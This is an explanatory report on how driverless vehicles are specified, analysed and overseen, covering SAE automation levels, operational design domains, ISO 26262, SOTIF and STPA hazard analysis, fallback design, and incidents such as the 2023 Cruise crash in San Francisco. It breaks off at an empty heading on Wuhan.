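# Autonomous vehicles in traffic systems: assuring their safety and deciding what humans must still do

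## How the vehicle, the operating company and the road authority share the work

In a driverless car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, and nobody needs to watch the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers around a fixed part of a city with the driver's seat empty. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. An operating company sends the cars out, answers their requests for help and fetches them when they break down. The road authority, usually a city or a state, runs the traffic signals, closes streets and manages the aftermath of crashes for all road users.

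Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known to engineers as J3016 and published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The April 2021 edition is still current, although the technically equivalent ISO/SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. J3016 defines terms but sets no requirements. Those come from national law and, in many countries, from UN regulations. The standard lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, though companies still use them.

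### One trip through the driving stack

Suppose a passenger orders a car to cross four kilometres of a city centre on a weekday evening. The company has already checked that the car is fit for the road and switched on its automated driving system, a step that SAE International calls dispatch. The company's software now assigns the trip and picks a route. SAE doesn't count any of this as driving. Its definition of the "dynamic driving task" covers the work done in real time (steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling) but not decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

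While the car is moving, data pass many times a second through the driving stack, the chain of components that make up the ADS. Software first turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and, in most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The sensors have different weaknesses. A camera can detect the colour of a traffic light but works poorly in glare, radar measures speed well in rain but gives only a coarse outline, and lidar captures shape but not colour. The next step is localisation, which finds the car's position, typically by matching sensor data against a detailed stored map. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, enough to place the car in the wrong lane.

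Suppose the list now contains a cyclist 22 metres ahead, riding at 5 metres a second, while the car travels at 10. Prediction assigns probabilities to the cyclist's next move, perhaps 90% for riding straight on and 10% for swinging out around a parked van. Planning scores possible paths for the car on collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. If the car starts braking at once, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it matches the cyclist's speed after 2.5 seconds and is still about 16 metres behind. If it holds its speed for three seconds first, the same braking leaves a gap of 75 centimetres. The planner therefore has to act on the 10% case before it is clear whether the cyclist will swing out. Control, the last stage, turns the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure and corrects for a wet road or a heavy load.

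Developers increasingly train a single neural network to handle several of these stages, so the stages are better understood as functions than as separate components.

Halfway through the trip, the car encounters a large, pale object in its lane. The automated driving system (ADS) cannot establish that the car could safely drive over it, so it stops the car and sends a request to the company's operations centre. A person there looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the ADS that it can proceed. SAE International uses nearly the same case as an example of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or advice while the ADS continues to do all the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by the largest American robotaxi operator, describes such an answer as advice that the ADS can use or reject.

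The advice from remote staff can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

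A few streets further on, a water main has burst and the city has closed the road. If the city publishes the closure as data and the company's software receives it in time, the car gets a new route. If not, the car's sensors have to detect the cones, or a police officer has to wave the car away, and the ADS must find another way with traffic behind it. A remote assistant may then draw a path around the works for the car to follow.

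### What the road authority runs

The equipment behind that closure notice is part of an intelligent transportation system, the engineering term for the sensors, computers and communications that an authority uses to monitor and direct traffic. Wire loops in the road surface, radar units and cameras count vehicles and measure their speed. Signal controllers set the red and green times, some to a fixed plan and some in response to those counts. The data go to the traffic management centre, the public control room where operators change signal plans, put warnings on electronic signs, close lanes and send crews to crashes.

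Some authorities have added V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") to these older tools. V2X lets vehicles exchange radio messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. For instance, a traffic signal can broadcast how long its green will last, or a transmitter on a works trailer can warn that the lane ahead is closed. These messages supplement a robotaxi's cameras, which already detect the signal's lights. The car must still be able to stop at a red light without a radio message, because most junctions have no transmitter.

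The road authority can affect the automated driving system (ADS) through the route and the road scene. For example, a control-room operator can remove a street from the network or turn a light red. The operator cannot steer the car and ordinarily cannot see what its software is about to do.

### Who watches the road, and who provides the fallback

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in who watches the road while the system is on and who provides the fallback. Fallback is the response when something in the system breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for.

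| Level | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver | Motorway feature that steers and keeps its distance |
| 3, conditional automation | The ADS | A person ready to take over | Traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
| 4, high automation | The ADS | The ADS | Robotaxi in a city district |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed together, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road, so the driver must watch for the rest and correct it at once. The term ADS applies only from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay able to respond to a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. The standard compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been listening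 for it. The person should also react to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, whether or not the ADS issues a request.

A Level 4 ADS may prompt someone in the driver's seat to take the wheel as it nears its limits, but nobody has to respond. If no one does, the ADS must handle the situation itself. A Level 3 system that can sometimes pull over unaided is still Level 3, because it cannot be relied on to do so whenever necessary.

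Those limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including roads, area, weather, time of day and traffic. In one SAE example, a vehicle operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A short stretch of faded lane markings need not count as leaving the ODD if the ADS can compensate by other means, but a longer stretch may.

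A Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not require a safe parking place, though people often assume it does. It covers a car that leaves the motorway lanes before stopping, but also one that stops in its path because nothing better was possible. The second car meets the definition but leaves the road authority with a blocked lane.

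Two points about the levels cause trouble in public debate. A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can offer Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. The level also depends on the manufacturer's design and instructions, so an observer cannot work it out by watching the car drive. A person asleep behind the wheel with a Level 2 feature engaged is still, in SAE terms, the driver. The levels therefore help to assign duties, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can perform them.

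### The places a person can occupy

Taking the driver out of the seat moves human work elsewhere and divides it up.

| Position | Where | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In the driver's seat | Drives, or supervises a Level 2 feature and completes the driving |
| Fallback-ready user | In the driver's seat, usually | Takes over from a Level 3 system on request |
| Safety driver | In a vehicle under test | Watches the ADS and takes over when needed |
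| Remote adviser (remote assistant) | Company operations centre | Answers the car's questions |
| Remote driver | Away from the controls, often far away | Steers, brakes and accelerates in real time |
| Fleet supervisor | Company operations centre | Puts cars into service, withdraws them, handles breakdowns and emergencies |
| Traffic controller | Traffic management centre | Changes signals, closes roads, sends crews |
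| Police officer | At the scene | Directs traffic by hand, voice or barrier |

In practice, these jobs differ in when the person has to act. A driver, whether in an ordinary car or remote, must act for each decision, and if they stop, nobody is driving. Remote driving is therefore not automation in SAE terms, even when the driver's seat is empty.

A safety driver watches and may intervene. The driver can go hours with nothing to do, then have a second or two to notice that the software has missed something. Someone using a Level 2 feature is officially performing part of the driving throughout, but spends much of the time watching in the same way. A fleet supervisor watches the whole service and can keep cars out of a flooded district without steering any of them.

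The remote adviser responds only when the ADS sends a request. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and they do not watch the cars continuously. They therefore cannot protect against a hazard the ADS fails to recognise, because it will not send a request. In Austin the ADS did send one, but the problem was the adviser's answer.

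A police officer has authority over an autonomous car but does not control it. The officer can lawfully order the car to ignore a stop sign, yet SAE International states that announcing this over a loudspeaker does not make the officer a remote driver. The order takes effect only if the car's microphones and cameras pick it up and the software interprets it correctly, or if someone at the operating company steps in.

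People also move between roles. A safety driver who takes hold of the wheel becomes the driver, and a dispatcher with the right equipment can become a remote driver. The SAE list of user roles does not include "safety driver", and companies have their own names for the job, such as Waymo's "autonomous specialist". In July 2026, Waymo had these specialists aboard its new Hyundai cars and was about to remove them from its cars in four new cities, where employees would ride first and the public later.

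### How much driverless service there is in late 2026

Dimauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In February it was giving over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. By early November, the research firm Sacra put its rides at more than 500,000 a week. A large share of them are in California. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the state regulator's data showed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles Waymo now drives there are without a passenger, but for a road authority they are traffic like any other.

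Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the number of Waymo's cities at 14 in early September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened, and Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, put it at 15 at the end of October. The cars are unevenly spread across these cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, relayed a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, against about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that this expansion took place in a single week in October. Waymo has also announced plans for London, Tokyo, Munich and Singapore.

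The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. In *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, 杨 (2026) wrote that the service had reached 30 cities by October and had driven about 34 million kilometres in the quarter and more than 390 million since it began. The quarterly figure is about 1.6 million miles a week, well under half of Waymo's rate in February. The total, some 240 million miles, is close to the 270 million that Waymo had driven with no one at the wheel in its five main areas by the end of June. The two totals may not be comparable, because Baidu's "autonomous" kilometres can include driving with staff aboard. The 30 cities also seem to include both full service and trials. Apollo Go carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the quarter, but it is still testing in London and Hong Kong.

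Newer entrants are at earlier stages. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes two permits announced in late October. One lets the carmaker Xpeng carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, as a last major test before full commercial approval. The other lets a Volkswagen joint venture test a Level 3 system on roads in Hefei, with a person in the car who must be ready to take over.

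## Setting the operating limits and finding the hazards

Before a company deploys a driverless car, its engineers have to write down the conditions in which it may drive, called the operational design domain (ODD). They also have to list what could go wrong in those conditions in a hazard analysis. Each condition they add to the ODD, such as rain or freeways, adds new hazards to the analysis.

### Writing the limits down

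ISO 34503, a standard that ISO (2023), the international standards body, issued for this purpose, sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for stating them. A closely related scheme, which *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes, has three main branches: scenery (roads and infrastructure), environment (weather and light) and dynamic objects (other road users). Engineers work down the branches and give each attribute a value or a range. Part of the result for an imaginary freeway service might look like this:

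| Branch | Attribute | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Listed freeways and ramps in one county | Stored map, before the trip |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Visible on at least one side | Cameras, during the trip |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Single-lane closures only | Published closures before the trip, sensors during it |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 8 mm an hour | Forecast before the trip, sensors during it |
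| Environment | Visibility | At least 135 m at 65 mph | Sensors, during the trip |
| Dynamic objects | Road users | All vehicles, including emergency vehicles | Sensors, during the trip |

The visibility limit depends on speed. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 134 metres to stop. In fog that cuts visibility to 100 metres, the same calculation gives a top speed of about 55 mph. Two separate limits, one for speed and one for visibility, would either keep the car out of fog it could handle at 55 mph or let it drive too fast for the visibility. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues more generally that tree-like lists are too simple for an ODD because they do not capture such relationships.

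Regulators let manufacturers set the operating limits but prescribe some of the conditions those limits must cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, area. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules in June 2026. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft rules, manufacturers must also describe speed limits, other road users and traffic.

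### Detecting the edge

The EU regulation requires the automated driving system (ADS) to detect when a condition of its operational design domain (ODD) no longer holds, anticipate exits from the ODD and, at the boundary, stop the car in a minimal risk condition. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring, so each developer has to design its own.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the task of staying within the operational design domain (ODD) into three parts, using driverless trucks that run between depots as its example. The truck must classify each condition correctly, compare it with what the ODD permits, and perform a stopping manoeuvre if the condition isn't permitted. If the ODD excludes heavy snow but the sensors classify it as light, the truck drives on, even though the comparison and the stopping manoeuvre both work. The paper therefore proposes tracking, for as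 long as the trucks are in service, the share of snowfalls that the sensors miss.

A neural network learns from examples, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that what it learns only approximates the ODD, which leaves parts of the domain poorly covered. A car can be inside every written limit and still meet a scene unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detectors look for such scenes by comparing new sensor data with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that engineers use the term "ODD monitoring" for this as well as for checks on rain or speed. A robotaxi needs both, because checks on rain or speed cannot detect an unfamiliar kind of barrier.

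The vehicle can respond by limiting how it drives instead of stopping immediately. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research that uses ODD monitoring to put the vehicle into a restricted mode before normal driving becomes unsafe. In the imaginary service, the car might slow down at 6 mm of rain an hour and leave the freeway at 8 mm. It might then return only when rainfall drops below 5 mm an hour, so that small changes around the limit don't make it repeatedly leave and rejoin the freeway.

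### Conditions that change overnight

A road's type stays the same for years and can be stored in a map, but roadworks can appear within an hour, in a layout that nobody has used at that spot before. The sensors detect only parts of the roadworks, such as some cones, a sign or a parked lorry, and the software has to infer from these that the road is closed. Excluding closed roads from the ODD doesn't remove this difficulty, because the car must still recognise a closure to stay out of it.

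Flooding is hard for autonomous cars to handle because their sensors measure the surface of the water better than its depth. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to restrict its service at times and places where floods on faster roads were more likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy. In effect, Waymo replaced a judgement that the car had made badly with limits that staff could set in advance. The drawbacks are that cars stay off some roads that turn out to be dry, and that a weather rule gives no protection against a burst water main on a clear day.

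Police control fits the format worst because it can't be written down as a range of values. An officer's gesture can override the map, the signal and the lane markings, and its meaning depends on where the officer stands and whom the officer is facing. Engineers have to build and test the ability to obey police directions. The EU regulation lists police officers and roadworks among the things that an ADS may have to handle inside its ODD. Both remain difficult in practice. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued recalls in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

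### Narrow limits or wide ones

The case for a narrow ODD is that people can analyse it. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, warned that the number of requirements for an automated car "explodes" with the variety of roads, weather and road users. He considered restricting the car to well-defined environments a partial solution.

But a car with a narrower ODD reaches its limits more often, and under the EU regulation, a car that reaches one mid-trip must stop. Weather makes this worse because it affects many cars at once. Suppose a storm pushes 300 cars in a fleet of 3,000 past their rain limit within a few minutes, and each needs two minutes of a remote adviser's time. With 70 advisers on duty, roughly Waymo's number in February 2026, the last cars would wait about eight minutes for an adviser, some of them in a traffic lane. A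 lower rain limit would make such delays more common.

Remote drivers could cover some of the gaps, but remote driving has its own ODD. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that remote driving depends on a stable network connection, so its ODD can break into "islands" of good coverage.

How strict a limit should be seems to depend on when the company can check it. The company can set strict limits on area, hours and forecast weather at little risk, because it checks them before the car leaves and a failed check only cancels the trip. It should be much more reluctant to exclude things the car can meet mid-trip, such as cones, sudden rain or a police officer in the road, because a car that cannot handle one of them may have to stop right there.

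### One closure, three kinds of hazard

Suppose it is 11.30 at night, and a driverless car with one passenger is travelling along a freeway at 65 mph. A contractor has closed every lane beyond the next exit for resurfacing. A diagonal line of cones directs traffic onto the exit ramp, floodlights shine from behind the cones, and workers are on foot further along the road. A police officer stands near the ramp. The car's map shows the freeway as open, and its sensors first detect the cones at 150 metres.

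The car could drive into the roadworks because a part fails, because every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, or because the people and machines give each other the wrong instructions. Engineers have a separate method for each cause.

#### A part fails: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the possible malfunctions, place each in a driving situation and rate the result on three scales, as Schildbach explains:

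| Scale | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the situation | E0, almost never | E4, very frequent |
| Controllability by an average driver | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

They then add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

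If the main brake controller fails as the car nears the cones, people could die, so severity is S3. A car that drives the freeways every night might encounter such closures a few times a month, which suggests an exposure rating of E3. In an ordinary car, the driver could use the parking brake or steer for the shoulder, so a controllability rating of C2 is plausible. The three numbers add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. With no driver, controllability becomes C3, and the same failure is rated ASIL C.

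Even that is too low for the brake controller as a whole. It could also fail in ordinary freeway traffic, where exposure is E4 and the total is 10, so it has to meet ASIL D. Engineers could make almost any failure look minor by dividing driving situations finely enough, but that would go against ISO 26262.

Schildbach expected controllability to rise to C3 for almost every hazard from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to do anything. As a result, safety goals generally get high ASILs, and controllability stops separating serious failures from minor ones, since nearly all get the same score. The lack of a driver also undermines an older assumption in the standard, that a car is safe once a faulty function has switched itself off. That assumption holds for cruise control, because the driver carries on driving, but a driverless car at 65 mph has to keep steering and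 braking after the fault.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose rating the car's fallback alongside controllability. Their "transferability" rating, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback), describes how well a car can switch to a backup and reach a safe stop in time without creating new dangers. They distinguish what the car is designed to do from what it can do in a particular scene. A car that can normally reach the shoulder might deserve T1, but only T2 where cones block the shoulder and it has to stop in its lane. The proposal is not part of ISO 26262, but it suits a driverless car better than a rating based on how a driver would react.

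In the freeway scene, the cones come into range at 150 metres. Braking from 65 mph takes 105 metres at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum target for such a stop under the EU regulation. That leaves 45 metres, or about a second and a half, to detect the fault and switch to the backup brakes. If that takes two seconds, the car reaches the cones at about 23 mph. The regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure, which gives some margin.

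ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware faults. The ASIL D target is no more than 10 dangerous failures in a billion hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, drives 17.5 million hours a year, so at the maximum rate it would have one such failure about every six years for each safety goal. Schildbach judged the standard's rates too high for the public to accept in automated cars, though he said finished systems generally fail far less often.

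#### Nothing is broken: ISO 21448

Most of what worries people about driverless cars is outside ISO 26262, because no part has failed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that expose them, which the standard calls triggering conditions. They sort driving scenarios into four areas:

| Area | The freeway closure | What engineers do |
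|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Complete line of upright cones on a dry night | Keep confirming that the car copes |
| Known, hazardous | Gaps where lorries have knocked cones over | Improve the design or restrict the ODD, then test again |
| Unknown, hazardous | A combination that nobody has listed | Search for it on roads, on tracks and in simulation |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd layout that the car would handle | Record it if it turns up |

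Engineers aim to shrink the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can measure progress on the known scenarios, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones remain from how often new ones still turn up.

In the freeway scene, the floodlights may dazzle the cameras, or a lorry may hide the sign. The US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* advises placing cones no more than 65 feet (20 metres) apart on a diagonal line where the limit is 65 mph. People see the line as a barrier, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find plenty of room to drive between them. The planner can also wrongly choose to drive through the cones to avoid a car that is merging too close. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones both because they failed to recognise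 the works and because they wrongly prioritised other hazards.

A high success rate can still leave a lot of failures. Suppose the software recognises 999 closures in every 1,000 and the fleet meets 200 a night. It will miss about one every five nights. If the company also has a list of published closures that covers 90% of them, the misses should fall to about one every fifty nights, provided the two safeguards fail independently. They probably don't, because a closure set up in a hurry after a crash is less likely to be on the list and more likely to have badly placed cones, which make it harder for the software to recognise.

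A neural network usually detects the cones, so engineers cannot check its rules by reading code. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adapts and supplements the other two standards for such components. Developers must derive specific safety requirements for the network from those for the whole car. They must also set requirements for the training and test data, check the data against them, and maintain it. Finally, they must analyse how the network's errors could cause harm, set out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the network in service.

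For the cone detector, a requirement might be to find a line of five cones at 150 metres on 99.9% of nights. The data would then have to include wet, fallen and floodlit cones, and the test images would have to come from different sites than the training images. If contractors started using a new kind of cone, the developer would have to check whether the data still represented the cones on the road.

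#### The wrong instruction: STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control instead of components. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) explains that it finds more causes of accidents than traditional methods, many of them without any failed part. Analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the information that comes back. Then they take each command in turn and ask when it would be dangerous. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways, which apply here to a remote adviser's message that the car may proceed:

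| How the command can be unsafe | At the closure |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The adviser mistakes the tail lights of works lorries for traffic and approves a path through the cones |
| Nobody gives it when the car needs it | The car waits in a live lane |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The adviser approves a path just before the officer starts waving traffic onto the ramp |
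| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The approval still applies after the contractor has moved the cones |

Next, the analysts look for causes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, gives three common ones for human operators: poor feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures or instructions. For example, glare may wash out the adviser's camera picture, the adviser may assume that the car would never propose a path through a closed road, or the instructions may cover only single-lane closures. Engineers can test a remedy for each cause, such as showing published closures beside the camera picture or making an approval expire after ten seconds.

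The adviser's wrong answer about the Austin school bus was a hazard of this type, and checking only for broken parts would have revealed nothing to fix. STPA produces long lists without probabilities, so the company still needs severity ratings and test results to decide what to fix first.

The control diagram also shows where no one is clearly responsible for a duty. At the closure, for example, the officer may have no direct way to reach the adviser, and the adviser may not know that the officer is there. The table gives one workable allocation of duties. As under the EU regulation, remote staff may order the car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the car is stationary, but they may not drive it.

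| Duty at the closure | Who holds it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the closure and its hours | Road authority | Prompt word from the contractor |
| Route cars away from it in advance | Remote staff | The published closure |
| Recognise a closure that is not on the map | Vehicle | Sensors and software tested on cones at night |
| Take the exit, or stop before the cones | Vehicle | Enough range to brake from 65 mph |
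| Detect a fault and stop safely | Vehicle | Backup steering, braking and power |
| Direct traffic at the scene | Police | Signals that the vehicle can recognise |
| Follow the officer's directions | Vehicle | A way to call remote staff if the gesture is unclear |
| Confirm a proposed way out after a stop | Remote staff | A clear, current view of the cones and the officer |
| Protect a car stopped in a live lane | Police | A phone line that remote staff answer at once |
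| Arrange the removal of a car that cannot move | Remote staff | A recovery crew and access to the road |
| Declare the road open again | Road authority | Confirmation that workers and cones have gone |

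## Designing what the vehicle does when it cannot continue

A driverless car that cannot continue must bring itself to a minimal risk condition through what engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. It needs enough working equipment to carry out the manoeuvre, and it must end up somewhere sensible. A car in San Francisco drove on after a crash in 2023 when it should have stayed where it was. At least a hundred cars in Wuhan stopped where they were in 2026, some on elevated expressways.

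### Keeping enough of the car working

The ADS first has to detect the fault. Each computer and actuator sends a short status message many times a second, and a separate circuit, called a watchdog, raises an alarm if the messages stop. Wrong output from a component that is still running is harder to detect, so the software also compares values that should agree, such as the vehicle's speed as measured by the wheel sensors and by radar, or the requested and actual steering angles.

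Braking, steering, power and computing each need a backup. Waymo's safety reports describe a second computer that runs all the time and can stop the car if the main one fails, a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and a backup braking system. Power is easy to get wrong because a short circuit on one supply can lower the voltage on the other unless a switch between them opens almost instantly.

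Suppose the main brake controller and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours of driving. If the car detects the first failure at once and stops within a minute, it has a one in six million chance of losing the second controller in that minute. On those assumptions, a car would lose both controllers about 0.003 times in a billion hours, compared with the strictest ISO 26262 target of 10 failures in a billion hours.

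Real systems do worse than this, partly because a backup can fail silently. If the company tests it once a month and the car drives 12 hours a day, a failed backup goes unnoticed for 180 hours on average, and the rate of losing both controllers rises to 18 per billion hours. Testing before each day's driving cuts that to 0.6. Both controllers can also be disabled by a single event, such as a software bug or water in a shared connector, which is called a common-cause failure. If only 1% of failures have a common cause, the car loses both controllers 100 times per billion hours, however often the company tests them. Engineers therefore try to make the backup different from the main system, with different code, a different supplier and wiring on the other side of the car.

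What the car should do next depends on what it has left. These are plausible responses on a fast road:

| What fails | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One side radar | Everything else | Finish the trip more slowly, avoid turns across fast traffic, then return to the depot |
| Main brake controller | Backup brakes, all sensors | Slow down and take the next exit |
| Main computer | Backup computer with a few sensors | Pull over onto the nearest shoulder |
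| All forward sensors | Brakes, steering and a stored path | Brake in the lane |

The first two rows describe degraded driving, in which the ADS continues under tighter limits. The last row works only if the main computer keeps storing an up-to-date stopping path before anything fails. A path computed half a second before the sensors failed can guide a few seconds of braking, but not much more.

### Why a stopped car is not always a safe car

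Take a car that has stopped in its lane on an elevated road where traffic moves at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second. A following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 6) = 42 + 64 = 106 metres.

The driver can usually see much further than that on a straight road in daylight, but a noise barrier on the inside of a bend may block the view. For a curve of radius R with the barrier a distance M from the middle of the lane, the driver can see roughly √(8RM) along the lane. With a radius of 400 metres and a barrier 2.4 metres away, that comes to 88 metres, and the driver hits the stopped car at about 53 km/h.

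The danger is greater at night if the stopped car has lost its lights. Dipped headlights might reveal an unlit car at 60 metres, which leaves the driver 18 metres to brake and results in a collision at about 85 km/h. Hazard lights are visible from much further away, but they don't show that the car is stationary. People generally sense that they are closing on an object only once its image grows faster than about 0.003 radians a second. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that happens at about 130 metres. The driver can then stop with 24 metres to spare, a distance the car covers in less than a second.

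Driving on to the next exit can be safer than stopping in the lane, even after a brake fault. Suppose the main brake controller has failed, the backup works, and the next exit is two minutes away. At the failure rate above, the chance of losing the backup in those two minutes is about one in three million. If the car stops in its lane instead, and 1,200 vehicles an hour use that lane, 40 drivers come up behind it in that time. If one driver in 100,000 fails to react in time, the chance of a collision is one in 2,500, and the car will probably be there for much longer than two minutes. Once a queue forms, drivers reach the stopped car slowly, but the hazard moves to the end of the queue.

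These numbers are only illustrative, but the gap between them is wide enough to support a general rule that the car should leave the road if its remaining equipment allows it, otherwise use the shoulder, and stop in the lane only as a last resort. To pull over, the car must be able to detect traffic in the lanes it crosses, and there must be a shoulder. On an elevated road with half a metre between the lane and the wall, a car that pulls over still blocks most of the lane.

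Whether a vehicle should stop in its lane also depends on speed. At 40 km/h, the same following driver needs only 27 metres to stop. Stopping in the lane is therefore far less dangerous on a city street, and there is less reason to move a car after something has gone wrong.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what happened next in a technical review that Cruise released in January 2024 with its lawyers' report.

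The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software then had to select between staying there and pulling over. It had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to clear the lane. The car moved towards the kerb with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Gioino (2026) gives the same distance in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The car stopped again only because one of its wheels was spinning against her leg, and the software treated the excessive wheel slip as a fault in the car.

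A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The braking and steering worked throughout, so more of the redundancy described above would have made no difference. The weakness was that one classification, made in a fraction of a second from poor data, decided whether the car moved. A safer rule would be to keep the car still after any significant impact until there is positive evidence that nobody is under or against it. The software can partly implement this rule by remembering what it was tracking. If it was tracking a pedestrian just before the impact and can't detect her afterwards, it should assume that she is underneath. The rule will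 sometimes leave a car blocking a street after it has hit a traffic cone, but that seems acceptable at city speeds.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that, with the old software, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

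### Wuhan, March 2026

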